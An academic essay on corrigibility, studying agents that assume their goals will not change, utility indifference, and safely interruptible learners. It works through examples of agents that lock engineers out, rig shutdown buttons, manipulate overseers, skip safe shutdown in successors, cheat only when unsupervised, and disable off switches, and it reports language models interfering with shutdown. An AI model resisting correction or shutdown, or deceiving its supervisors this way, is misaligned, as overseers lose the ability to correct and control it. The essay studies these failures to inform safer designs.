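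Evidence can change the estimate of a robot that starts with a 0.01 probability that its goal will change, but a robot that starts out certain its goal won't change stays at zero. Suppose the first robot sees an attempt to change its goal begin. This was certain to happen if the goal is going to change and about 6% likely if it isn't, so the robot's probability of a change rises from 0.01 to 0.01 / 0.069, or about 0.144. This is still far below the accurate 0.95, but further evidence can raise it. If the robot then receives a progress report that is 50 times more likely if the attempt is succeeding than if it is failing, its probability of a change rises to about 0.89.

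| The robot's probability of | Accurate model | Certain of no change | 99% sure of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fault found | 0.60 | 0.186 | 0.194 |
| an attempt | 0.56 | 0.060 | 0.069 |
| an attempt, after it learns of the fault | 0.90 | 0.310 | 0.345 |
| a fault found, after it sees an attempt begin | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| a change, after it sees an attempt begin | 0.95 | 0 | 0.144 |

The ability to learn has a drawback, because the robot has more reason to resist a change it considers more likely. At a probability of 1%, blocking the change is worthwhile if the robot would lose more than 100 times as much from the change as from blocking it. At 14.4%, the threshold falls to about seven times. A 99% belief that its goals will not change therefore leaves the robot with almost all of the false predictions while nothing is happening, and does much less to discourage resistance once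 the overseers start to act.

In *Why Conditionalize*, the philosopher David Lewis recommends full conditioning for an idealized thinker who can't mistake its evidence and would only lose by hedging. He accepts Jeffrey's milder revision for fallible thinkers. The robot's assumption fits neither case well because it isn't evidence. The designer chose 99% for its effect on the robot's behaviour, and the robot's evidence supports only 46.8%.

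### Agents that do not draw the consequences

The calculations so far describe an agent that works out everything its beliefs imply. Real agents have limited time and memory. An agent might keep predicting its overseers accurately if it never connects what it knows about them with its assumption that its goals will not change.

People often hold beliefs in this way. Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), gives himself as an example. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He did not notice the contradiction, because he used these beliefs on different occasions. Lewis says that his beliefs were in fragments, each of them consistent, and that people avoid trouble from contradictions by not reasoning from a mixture of fragments. When he finally put the three beliefs together, he at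 once decided that both ran northeast-southwest. He kept the belief that they were parallel, presumably because he had better grounds for it.

Robert Stalnaker also allowed, in *Inquiry* (1984), that a person's behaviour at one time might come from several separate belief states. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe such a person with a table that lists the information available in each kind of situation. Their character Jack can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but he can't remember who lives in 23-H when someone asks him. A person acts rationally in each situation by maximizing expected utility with the probabilities available there.

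A table for the delivery robot might have one row for planning, where its goal is certain to last, and another for forecasts, where its overseers have a 56% chance of attempting a change. The robot would then have no motive to resist a change but would still forecast accurately. Designers would want this combination, but it depends on which belief goes with which situation. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. They compare her with a second witness who picks out beardless men and describes a bearded one. Both witnesses hold the same contradictory beliefs but behave in opposite ways. Similarly, a robot with its two rows swapped would tell its overseers that no change was coming while it planned to prevent one.

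Fragmentation also blocks some false predictions more easily than others. Lewis points out that only inferences from a single premise are sure to stay within one fragment. "My goal will not change" implies on its own that no attempt to change it will succeed, so fragmentation does not stop the robot from underestimating its overseers' power. To conclude that they are satisfied, the robot must also use what it knows about how they respond to faults and how often their attempts succeed. If it keeps that knowledge in another fragment, it can still judge their opinion and intentions correctly.

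A designer would still have to know when the fragments will stay apart. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* (2014) that the theory doesn't explain this. Calling a fragment active only means that the person is acting on the beliefs in it, so the theory redescribes the behaviour without predicting it. A useful prediction would depend on the conditions that bring a belief to mind, such as how recently someone used it or whether a cue is present. A person who can't name Oregon's capital may remember it on seeing the letters "Sal". Similarly, the word "retraining" in a calendar might prompt a robot to connect its planning assumption with its knowledge of the overseers.

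Norby also objects that the fragmentation theory makes belief too easy to attribute. If someone says that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat, a listener who knows the tooth isn't gold may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. Stalnaker calls this acceptance and distinguishes it from belief. But on Norby's reading, the theory counts it as belief, because the listener acts in one situation as if the tooth were gold. Overseers have the same difficulty telling belief from acceptance when they see a robot plan as if its goal will last.

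An agent can also notice a consequence it has missed when someone asks about it. Elga and Rayo give the puzzle of finding an English word that ends in "mt". Most readers already know how to spell "dreamt", but this doesn't help them until they connect it to the puzzle. A robot might keep its assumption that its goals won't change apart from its knowledge of the overseers for months, until someone asks it to explain why the overseers have booked an engineer. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access, which is based on how a thinker processes its representations. If the robot has missed the consequence only because it hasn't done enough processing, more computing time could help it find the consequence.

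Inconsistent beliefs can also cost the robot money. Suppose its planning fragment assigns no chance to a change of goal, while its forecasting fragment assigns about a 53% chance to a successful attempt to change it. Someone could pay the planning fragment a penny for a ticket that pays £1 if the goal changes, then charge the forecasting fragment 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if an attempt succeeds. The two payouts always cancel, leaving the robot 49p poorer. Omohundro's case for expecting capable systems to be consistent rests on losses of this kind.

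Greater capability may not end fragmentation, though. Egan (2008) argues in *Seeing and believing* that some thinkers would do better with fragmented beliefs even if they had unlimited processing power, because of how they form beliefs. Elga and Rayo take him to mean mechanisms, such as perception, that produce beliefs immediately but are sometimes wrong. An error does less damage if it stays in one fragment, and the same would be true of a false assumption about goals. So a very capable agent might keep the assumption apart from its other beliefs, but neither its designer nor its overseers can count on this without knowing how it stores and uses its beliefs. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models draw the consequences of such an assumption.

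### Beliefs adopted for other reasons

An agent might believe that its goal will last for reasons that have nothing to do with its overseers. It may have read that its goal is stored on a chip that no one can rewrite, or its designer may have set the probability directly. The belief can still affect whether the agent expects its overseers to be satisfied, even though the agent did not infer it from their satisfaction.

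However, where a belief comes from doesn't limit what follows from it. A driver who hears about a jam on the radio has reason to think an accident is more likely, even if the announcer knows nothing about accidents. Likewise, if the designer types in the probability of a goal change and the robot conditions on it, the robot will assign a lower probability to a fault, whatever the designer intended. Only a different procedure would prevent this, such as the intervention do(no change), which would leave the probability of a fault at 0.6 and that of an attempt at 0.56.

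The objection is right about beliefs that come with a specific reason. Suppose the robot believes the story about the chip and thinks its overseers haven't heard it. The chip explains why an attempt would fail but doesn't affect whether the overseers will find a fault or act on one. The robot's probability that an attempt would succeed drops to zero, but it still accurately assigns a probability of 0.6 to a fault and 0.56 to an attempt. If it thinks the overseers also know about the chip, it will expect fewer attempts, since they would have little reason to try, but it can still be right about their opinion of its work.

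A designer who gives the robot a false reason can therefore influence which false prediction it makes. A robot that believes the chip story has the advantage of still taking complaints about wet parcels seriously. But it will also expect software updates to leave its goal unchanged, and will misread a technician's note that the chip has accepted a new file.

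## What goes wrong in planning

An agent that wrongly assumes its goal won't change overvalues plans whose benefits come late. It also has no reason to prepare for a change. Some ways of building in the assumption lead it to act as if it could influence events that it can't.

### A project interrupted halfway

Suppose the delivery robot can spend the week on one of two projects. Rebuilding its loading bay is worth 10 to its present goal if the goal lasts, and −5 if the overseers change the goal midway and the bay is left in pieces. Tidying its routes is worth 6 either way. With the accurate probability of a change from the earlier example, 0.532, the expected value of rebuilding is

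0.468 × 10 + 0.532 × (−5) ≈ 2.0

so the robot would do better to tidy its routes. If it is certain that its goal will last, it values rebuilding at 10 and starts to take the bay apart. At 99% certainty it still values rebuilding at 9.85. The mistake changes its choice only when a change is fairly likely, because rebuilding really is the better project as long as the probability of a change is below about 0.27.

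A robot with adjusted payoffs makes the same choice. The correction term offsets the robot's loss if its goals change, but only in its utility function, so the overseers are still left with a dismantled loading bay.

Neither robot will give up any value to stay flexible. Suppose it could rebuild the bay one half at a time, which is worth 9 if the goal lasts and 5 if it doesn't. This has the highest expected value of the three options, about 6.9. But a robot that plans as if its goal won't change will choose the option worth 10 if the goal lasts, because it expects never to need the precaution.

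An accurate forecast would correct this error but also restore the robot's incentive to resist. If the robot could lock the engineers out, and doing so subtracted 2 from a plan's value, rebuilding behind a locked door would be worth 8, more than any other option.

### Successors that do not shut down

Soares and colleagues prove a more serious version of this result for the agent with the correction term f(a₁). In their example, an agent starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It can write the software so that the machines stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this takes a little extra effort.

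Suppose the quick version of the software is worth 100 to normal work, and the careful version 99. If someone presses the button, the shutdown utility U_S gives −1,000 to the quick version, because the machines keep running, and 0 to the careful one. The correction term is the value of normal work minus the expected value of U_S:

f(quick) = 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100

f(careful) = 99 − 0 = 99

After a press, the agent that wrote the quick version gets −1,000 + 1,100 = 100, and the agent that wrote the careful version gets 0 + 99 = 99. Both values are the same as without a press, so the agent writes the quick version. If the penalty were a million instead of a thousand, the correction term would grow to offset it.

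Theorem 6 in the paper shows that, in general, if one action is better for normal work by ε and another is better for shutdown by δ, the agent takes the first, however small ε and however large δ. The designer put the penalty into U_S to make the agent care about the machines, but the correction term cancels that penalty. An agent that literally believes no one will press the button makes the same choice because it sees no use for a stop function.

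Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study the same weakness in a model where shutdown is complete only when the first agent and every agent it built have stopped. Their proof that utility indifference leads to obedience requires assuming that the best first action for normal work always leaves the agent able to shut everything down later, and the quick software breaks this assumption.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds a similar weakness in a cruder scheme, in which the agent gets a reward for shutting down equal to what it would have expected to receive from the moment it came within reach of the button. That scheme also fails to make the agent preserve shutdown in the agents it builds. It may give the agent a reason to take a route that avoids the button, because this reward doesn't make up for what the agent could have gained by going another way.

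### The coin and the arm

In the examples so far, the agent only neglects what would happen after its shutdown button is pressed. Soares and colleagues also describe a case in which the agent acts as if it could control a coin toss. Its normal utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or it can build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

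With the correction term, the agent values each action by the normal utility it expects given that no one and nothing presses the button. If it watches, the button has no connection with the coin, so the value is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The definition of conditional probability gives

P(heads | no press; arm) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

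and the value is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which does nothing to the coin. On tails, the arm presses the button and the agent collects compensation for the normal work it would have expected without a press. Since the only cases without a press are now cases with heads, that compensation is 10.

The arm doesn't have to be reliable. If it failed half the time, the button would stay unpressed in all heads cases and half the tails cases, so the probability of heads given no press would be 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds. The agent would value the arm at about 6.7, still more than 5.

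This is consistent with Theorem 4, under which the agent won't sacrifice normal work just to make a press more or less likely. The agent gains because the arm changes which coin tosses coincide with an unpressed button. It can also gain this way by removing a link between the coin and the button. If someone else had built an arm that pressed the button on heads, leaving it in place would be worth 0 and removing it would be worth 5.

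The same incentives become dangerous when people take the place of the arm. Soares and colleagues point out that programmers might try to shut the agent down after something its flawed utility function counts as very good news. The agent would then have a reason to change the programmers so that they no longer reacted this way. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing damage whenever events turned out worse than it expected, so that people would press the button for it. It would also have reason to take wild gambles if every outcome except the best one led people to press the button.

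### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to what David Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news". Lewis was criticizing evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken. For example, someone might avoid the doctor because people who visit doctors are more often ill. Staying at home is good news about their health, but it doesn't make them healthier. Causal decision theory, which Lewis preferred, judges an action only by what it causes.

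The agent with the arm makes a similar mistake, because it treats an unpressed button as though it helped the coin land heads. The comparison isn't exact, since an evidential decision theorist with accurate probabilities and no correction term would have no reason to build the arm. Learning that it had built the arm would leave the chance of heads at one half. The arm looks valuable only to an agent that also assumes the button will stay unpressed. Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the mistake, a possibility discussed later.

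### A fixed probability other than zero

A designer might suspect that the trouble comes from treating a press as impossible, and choose a more moderate number. Arbital considers an agent that plans as if the probability of a press were fixed at 25%, whatever it does:

value of a = 0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; a]

Because the weights are fixed, the agent gains nothing just by changing the chance of a press. But it can still choose which events coincide with a press. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if, and only if, the asteroid hits. Every hit now coincides with a press, and the agent gives the cases with a press a weight of 25%. It therefore acts as if it had cut the chance of a hit from 99% to 25%. It can also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket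 loses, and act as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

An agent that gave a button press no weight would act as if the asteroid were certain to miss and the ticket certain to win. Raising the weight to 25% makes the imagined effect smaller but leaves the agent with the same reason to seize the button. Arbital distinguishes this from the failure of an agent with no adjustment, which might want the button pressed because an asteroid strike counts for less under the shutdown goal. The agent with fixed weights instead acts as if tying the button to the asteroid made the asteroid less likely to hit.

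Choosing the right probability doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent's plan can make it wrong. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule that lets the agent take only an action that makes the assumed probability true. In Arbital's example, the agent first assumes a 10% chance of a press. Pressing if the asteroid hits then seems to reduce the chance of a hit to 10%, but this plan raises the real chance of a press to 99%. If the agent assumes 99% instead, pressing if the asteroid misses looks better, because it seems to reduce the chance of a hit to 1%. That plan lowers the real chance of a press to 1%, which makes pressing if the asteroid hits look best again, so no assumption matches the plan it leads to.

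*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (Armstrong, 2017) gives a version in which the agent manipulates a human's choice of goal. The human will later tell the agent to maximize either u or v, with even odds, but the agent can control the decision. The agent also holds a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the agent can raise whichever utility the human chose to 1. Otherwise u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. If the agent leaves the human alone, its expected utility is 0.1 when the human chooses u and 0.55 when the human chooses v, an average of 0.325.

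Suppose the designer adjusts the payoffs so that the agent always weighs the two choices equally. The agent does best by making the human choose u if the ticket wins and v if it loses, so the human's decision only repeats the result of the lottery. The agent values this plan at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, as if it had raised the ticket's chance of winning to one half. The real expected score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

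The tax dodger in Thorstad's paper reasons in much the same way. He thinks he will be better off keeping his money whether or not the authorities jail him, so he decides not to pay. He treats the chance of jail as fixed, although not paying raises it.

Thorstad sees the same pattern in agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to be neutral about how long they run. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins on a grid for two steps, or for five if it first moves onto a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent would use the button when the extra time was worth it. A neutral agent divides its runs evenly between the two lengths, however many more coins the longer run offers, and collects as many coins as it can within each. Hudson also objects that comparing only histories of equal length treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed.

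### Ignoring the change and misjudging people

None of these errors requires a false belief about the overseers. The robot that rebuilds its loading bay and the agent that writes the quick software could both know exactly what the overseers think of their work. They go wrong by ignoring what happens after their goals change. The agents in the coin, asteroid and lottery examples also draw a conclusion from the button staying unpressed, but it is about those events, not the overseers. All of these errors would remain if a random device decided when to change the agent's goal.

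Other planning errors arise only because the outcome depends on a decision by people. Suppose the delivery robot can ask its overseers for a second van. Preparing the request lowers the robot's payoff by 3, and getting the van raises it by 5. The overseers will answer before any retraining, and will agree only if they have found no fault with the robot's work. The accurate probability of no fault is 0.4, so the request is worth 0.4 × 5 − 3 = −1. A robot that has conditioned on its goal staying the same puts that probability at 0.814 and values the request at about 1.1, so it prepares the request because it overestimates how satisfied its overseers are. A robot with adjusted payoffs would also prepare the request, even though its world model still held the accurate probability of 0.4.

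The robot would not make this mistake if a random device decided on the change instead, or if the robot first read a review that listed the fault. But the review would not stop the robot from rebuilding the loading bay, because the robot would still give no weight to a change of goal.

Randomness can also make an agent mispredict people in a different way. If the overseers' command to change the agent's goal passes through a channel that occasionally fails, a designer can have the agent plan as if the command will fail. Armstrong notes that the agent is then planning for an odd world, where people have tried to change its goal and failed. They may be trying again, attempting to shut the agent down, and panicking that something so improbable has happened.

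An agent can also misjudge people without assuming anything about its own goals. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that has to learn the preferences of the operator it tries to serve. It knows that manipulating the operator would distort what the operator tells it in one of two ways, but not which. It manipulates the operator anyway and interprets the answer by assuming the distortion it thinks more likely. If that guess is wrong, the expected result for the operator is −2/3, whereas following the instruction without manipulation would have given 2/3 in either case. The agent considers every possible event, and the loss comes entirely from its false belief about the operator.

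### Why designers might want some of this

An agent meant to pursue its present goal until someone corrects it shouldn't hedge against the correction. If the delivery robot gave full weight to the 53% chance of retraining, it would favour actions whose effects would survive it, such as signing a two-year contract that bound the company to its current delivery methods. The contract would serve the robot's present goal but hinder overseers who wanted to change those methods. Soares and colleagues accept that the agent must show even the behaviour in Theorem 6 to act exactly like a maximizer of U_N before a press.

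Hudson deliberately builds this policy into his design. The agent can refuse an update without penalty, and its reward for each action is what it would have earned under the original goal if it had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. In his example, an agent heads for a target across a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a nearby button blocks such requests. The reward makes the agent walk straight to the target and shut down if asked. Under the same rule, rebuilding the bay would be worth 10 to the delivery robot.

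Hudson proves that his method does not reduce performance, but the theorem counts reward only up to the first update signal, and the −5 penalty for a half-dismantled bay comes later. The overseers have no reason to mind if the penalty only reflects that the robot will fall short of a faulty goal, but if it reflects parcels lost in the rubble, they would want the robot to rebuild one half at a time.

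So this defence justifies part of the long-project error, but not building the arm or seizing the button, which do nothing for the present goal. It also doesn't make Theorem 6 acceptable to overseers, who would gladly give up a little normal work for machines that stop on command. Hudson proposes an extension meant to make agents pass corrigibility on to any agents they create.

It is harder to specify how much effort an agent should put into making sure it can still shut down. Soares and colleagues reject the answer "at all costs", because such an agent would use up valuable resources checking again and again.

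## What goes wrong in gathering information and learning from experience

An agent could avoid some bad plans by finding out whether its goal will change. But if it assumes its goal will last, it sees no reason to check, and it may explain away any evidence of change that it comes across. Some learning algorithms build in this assumption, so the agent never learns to expect interruptions, however many it experiences.

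### The value of a forecast

Information helps an agent only if it might change what the agent does. Its value is the expected utility of choosing with the information, minus the expected utility of choosing without it. With the accurate probability of a change, 0.532, the delivery robot tidies its routes for a certain 6 instead of rebuilding its loading bay, which brings 10 if its goal lasts and −5 if it doesn't. Now suppose an engineer who knows the schedule can tell it for certain whether its goal will change. The robot would rebuild if the answer was no and tidy if the answer was yes, so before asking it expects

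0.468 × 10 + 0.532 × 6 ≈ 7.87

and the answer is worth 7.87 − 6 = 1.87. Advice from someone who is right 80% of the time would be worth about 0.33.

A robot that is certain its goal will last expects the engineer to answer "no". It values rebuilding at 10 whether or not it asks, so it places no value on the answer and won't ask if asking takes even a second of delivery time. A robot that is 99% certain sees a 1% chance of an answer that would make it tidy instead, which would improve its payoff by 11, so it values the answer at 0.11. A robot with adjusted payoffs places no value on the answer, because only the cases without a change affect its choice, and in those the engineer always answers "no".

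All three of these robots have more to gain from asking than the accurate one does, because they are about to rebuild. Rebuilding is actually worth about 2.0, and acting on the answer would raise that to 7.87.

A designer may still prefer a robot that doesn't ask, because an accurate robot could use the engineer's answer to resist a change. Suppose the accurate robot can lock the engineers out, but doing so reduces the value it gets by 2. Without the answer, it will rebuild behind a locked door, with an expected value of 8. With the answer, it could lock the door only when a change was coming, with an expected value of 0.468 × 10 + 0.532 × 8 ≈ 8.94. The answer is therefore worth up to 0.94 to the robot.

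### What else the agent leaves unexamined

A robot that assumes its goal will last has less reason to ask what its overseers dislike about its work. Its goal ignores wet parcels, so a complaint about them matters to the robot only if it affects something the goal does count, such as the request for a second van. The overseers will refuse that request if they have found a fault, so learning the result of their review first could keep the robot from asking in vain. Learning the result is worth 0.8 to a robot with accurate beliefs, but only 0.56 to one that assumes its goal will last, because that robot already thinks a fault unlikely.

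The robot has no reason to ask what its next goal would be, because it doesn't expect one. A robot that accurately predicted goal changes might want to know, since the rebuilding could be worth starting if the new goal still called for a loading bay.

The robot also has no reason to check that its overseers can still correct it. If they send corrections by radio and the receiver has failed, testing it would take a minute away from deliveries and gain the robot nothing. Armstrong notes that an indifferent AI may dismantle the shutdown button's equipment if it needs the raw materials. He concludes that designers have to combine indifference with more active measures.

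The assumption can also lead an agent to put too much effort into gathering information that is useful only later. Armstrong proves that an indifferent agent that can gain *a* now or *b* later will wait whenever *b* is larger, even if it knows that it will have a different goal by then and will never receive *b*. The delivery robot might use its last week before retraining to do a traffic survey that would help only with its present goal and would not be useful until next month.

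### Indifferent agents and uncertain ones

Designers could instead make an agent unsure of its values, so that it has something to learn from its overseers. Armstrong's *Learning values versus indifference* compares the two approaches. Suppose the robot thinks its overseers are equally likely to want fast deliveries or dry parcels. A fast plan is worth 10 if they want speed and 0 if they want dry parcels. A careful plan is worth 2 if they want speed and 6 if they want dry parcels. Without asking, the robot does best with the fast plan, which is worth 5 on average. If it asks first, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Asking raises the expected value by 3, so the robot has a reason to ask and to stay in contact with its overseers.

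But if the robot treats their answer as settling what is right, it would rather hear "fast", worth 10, than "dry", worth 6. It gains 2 by getting them to say "fast", perhaps by asking on a day when they are in a hurry. An indifferent robot that currently pursues speed would get a compensation of 4 for switching to dry parcels, so it expects 10 either way. It won't give up any reward to influence the answer, or even to hear it.

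Armstrong considered compensating the agent so that both answers would be equally attractive but it would still want to learn. He couldn't get this to work. A commenter replied that the agent manipulates people only because it takes their word as the truth. If it treated their answer as evidence of what they want, it would gain nothing by getting them to give a false one. The commenter conceded that nobody knows how to write down the model of people this would require.

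Uncertain agents can also avoid learning. In an example that Armstrong took from a comedy sketch, an agent is split evenly between valuing cake and valuing death, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can ask which is right. If it asks, it will bake a cake half the time and cause three deaths half the time. Scoring both outcomes by its present, divided values gives

0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1

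If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It scores this higher than asking, so it doesn't ask. Its mistake is to judge its later actions by its current values, which the answer will replace. Judged by the values it would hold when it acts, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

Correcting this mistake isn't enough. If the agent can already predict that the answer will be "cake", asking is again worth 1 and staying ignorant 1.5. Armstrong therefore adds a condition. For every action a and every fact h, the agent's expected later probability that a utility function u is correct must equal its present probability:

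E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h)

An agent that knows what it will come to value must already value it, so it can't gain by avoiding the question. But Armstrong didn't know how to build such an agent, so he turned to indifference, a rougher alternative that he could specify.

### How the error survives evidence

Armstrong modelled his condition on a rule for ordinary beliefs, the conservation of expected evidence. Let h be the proposition that the goal will change and o something the agent might observe. Then

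P(h) = P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not o) × P(not o)

If P(h) is zero, both terms on the right must also be zero, so an agent that gives h a prior of zero always has to look for another explanation.

Suppose a robot that is certain its goal will last receives a message that retraining starts at noon. It gives a 90% probability to a faulty receiver, 9% to a drill and 1% to a real attempt that will fail. Its camera then shows engineers at the charging dock. This is 90% likely in a drill or a real attempt, but only 1% likely if the receiver is merely faulty. Next, the engineers load a new goal file, which is 90% likely in a real attempt, 2% likely in a drill and 1% likely with a faulty receiver. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities at each stage:

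| The robot's explanation | After the message | After the engineers arrive | After the new file |
|---|---|---|---|
| a faulty receiver | 90% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| a drill | 9% | 81.8% | 16.5% |
| an attempt that will fail | 1% | 9.1% | 82.6% |
| a successful change | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The robot never considers the true explanation. It does abandon each explanation it considers once the evidence counts against it, so an overseer who watched it revise its views might think it was learning normally.

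A robot with a small positive prior can correct itself. If each sign is five times as likely when a change is coming as when it isn't, and the signs are independent, then after n signs

odds of a change = prior odds × 5ⁿ

If the robot starts at a probability of 1%, two signs raise it to about 20% and three raise it to about 56%. The robot no longer prefers to rebuild its loading bay once the probability reaches about 27%, so it changes its plan after the third sign. After two signs, it also has more reason to ask the engineer, because the answer would be worth about 2.2 to it. If the robot started at one in ten million, it would need ten signs to change its plan.

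The number of signs matters less if another explanation predicts them equally well. Suppose the robot assigns a 1% probability to a real change and 9% to a drill, and the overseers' drills look exactly like real retraining. However many signs the robot sees, a drill stays nine times as likely as a change, so these signs can't raise the probability of a change above 10%. To go higher, the robot needs evidence that a drill wouldn't produce. It has the same difficulty telling a retraining attempt that will succeed from one that will fail, and the evidence that separates them may not appear until the change is almost complete.

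### Learners that never expect an interruption

The assumption can also be part of the way an agent learns. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. This lowers the average reward for carrying to 0.5, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors, although the shutdowns were never meant to be part of its task.

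To keep them out of the task, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour. The agent learns as though it had chosen to stop. Whether it then comes to expect interruptions depends on how it updates its estimates. Write Q(s, a) for the estimated value of action a in situation s, r for the immediate reward, s′ for the next situation and γ for a discount on later rewards. After each step, Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards

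r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′)

while another standard algorithm, Sarsa, moves it towards

r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot does one job a day. Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because carrying a box is the best action there. A forced stop lowers only the estimate for stopping. Sarsa averages over what actually happens, including the stops, so its value for going outside is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the Sarsa robot stays inside.

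Sarsa needs only a small change to ignore interruptions when it learns. The modified version, Safe Sarsa, updates using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa both end up choosing the actions that would be best if no one ever interrupted them again. The proof requires a finite task in which the agent can get from any situation to any other, and the agent must keep trying every action. Interruptions therefore can't succeed every time at first, although their success rate can rise towards 100%.

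The proof that ordinary Sarsa lacks this property uses a task with two situations and a discount factor of 0.5. Staying in the first situation earns 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 1.8. Moving to the second earns 1 per step, for a total of 2, but people can interrupt the agent there. If they do so at least half the time, moving is worth no more than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first situation, where no one will interrupt it.

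Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. On average over time, it comes to act as well as it would if interruptions were over. They leave open whether every algorithm can have this property, and how to handle interruptions scheduled in advance, which they think may need "a completely different solution". An agent that is switched off at two every night should put its work in order beforehand, but it won't if it acts as though no one will switch it off.

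### Whether more capable agents would share the blindness

Arbital objects that these Q-learning agents are safe to interrupt only because they can't represent an interruption, and so never learn that one is possible. It considers this limitation unlikely to be typical of a general AI. The results don't cover agents that can rewrite themselves, or agents that understand how a shutdown would affect their goals.

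However, an agent can learn to avoid its off switch without understanding it. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that a learner might try locking a door or disabling the operator and find that it then earns rewards for longer. The paper proposes deceiving the agent after an interruption, so that it believes it is still acting and earning reward.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two neural-network learners in a small warehouse. The direct route to the goal crosses a tile where the agent has a 50% chance of getting stuck until the episode ends. The agent can take a longer route to press a button that turns this interruption off. A2C, which learns from its own behaviour much as Sarsa does, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, but only after a small change to its code made it record the action forced on it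 instead of the one it had proposed.

The same blindness was harmful in another of the paper's tests. On its way to gold worth a reward of 50, an agent could drink whisky for a reward of 5, but it would then act at random most of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the next step as if it could still walk straight to the gold. A version of Rainbow that used Sarsa's update rule learned to avoid the whisky.

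*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) found the same trade-off among four algorithms. Two left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, and the other two avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. To get both right, a designer has to decide which changes the algorithm should treat as interruptions and which as facts about its environment.

In another of their experiments, an agent chose between a simulated task and a real one, each with a flaw in its reward that the agent could exploit. Whenever it chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation and stopped the real task if the policy cheated there. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning ended up choosing the real task and trying to cheat, and it never adapted even though it was caught and received a penalty of 3 each time. Ordinary Sarsa moved to the simulated task,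 which no one supervised. An evolutionary algorithm, which looks only for the policy with the highest total reward, learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in the real task. Langlois and Everitt argue that learners that don't take the supervisor into account may be preferable, because overseers can see from their failures that the reward is flawed.

These experiments confirm that designers can make simple learners ignore interruption. They don't answer Arbital's objection, because none of the learners had a general understanding of people or switches. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, came closer by giving the warehouse test to language models as a text grid, with no explanation of the symbols. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a near-perfect safety score, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. When the shutdown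 came, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Its score therefore doesn't show how it would act once it understood the tile.

Other language models evidently do understand shutdown mechanisms. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues found that some leading models interfered with an explicit shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. The models that Biyani and colleagues tested could read each shutdown request, so their high rates of compliance can't be due to not knowing about the requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system that the agent can't tamper with. Such mechanisms don't depend on whether the agent expects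 an interruption.

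## What goes wrong in cooperation between the agent and its overseers

Overseers can stop an agent with a shutdown mechanism it can't tamper with, whatever the agent expects. But they also need it to hand over unfinished work, keep records that others can use and forecast next week's deliveries. The agent and its overseers have to predict each other to work together, and an agent that wrongly assumes its goal will last disagrees with them about its own future. When they act because they expect the goal to change, the agent has to find some other reason for their actions. Economists have studied a similar disagreement between firms and customers who don't foresee how their own tastes will change.

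### People who expect to keep their present preferences

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) asked whether a person who makes the best possible plan today will still follow it later. He concluded that they generally won't, even if nothing unexpected happens, because the weight people give to a pleasure depends on how far off it is. Strotz calls a person who doesn't recognize this a "spendthrift". Recognizing it lets a person bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him up, or choose a plan that takes their later disobedience into account.

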